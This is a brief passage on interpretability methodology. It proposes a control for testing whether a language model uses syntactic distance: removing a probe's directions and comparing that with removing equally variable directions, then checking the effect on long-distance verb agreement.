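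The same experiment on sentence syntax would need a stricter control, such as removing directions along which the representations vary just as much but which don't help predict syntactic distance. If the model used syntactic distance, removing the probe's directions should impair verb agreement with a distant subject more than it impairs predictions that don't depend on the syntax tree.
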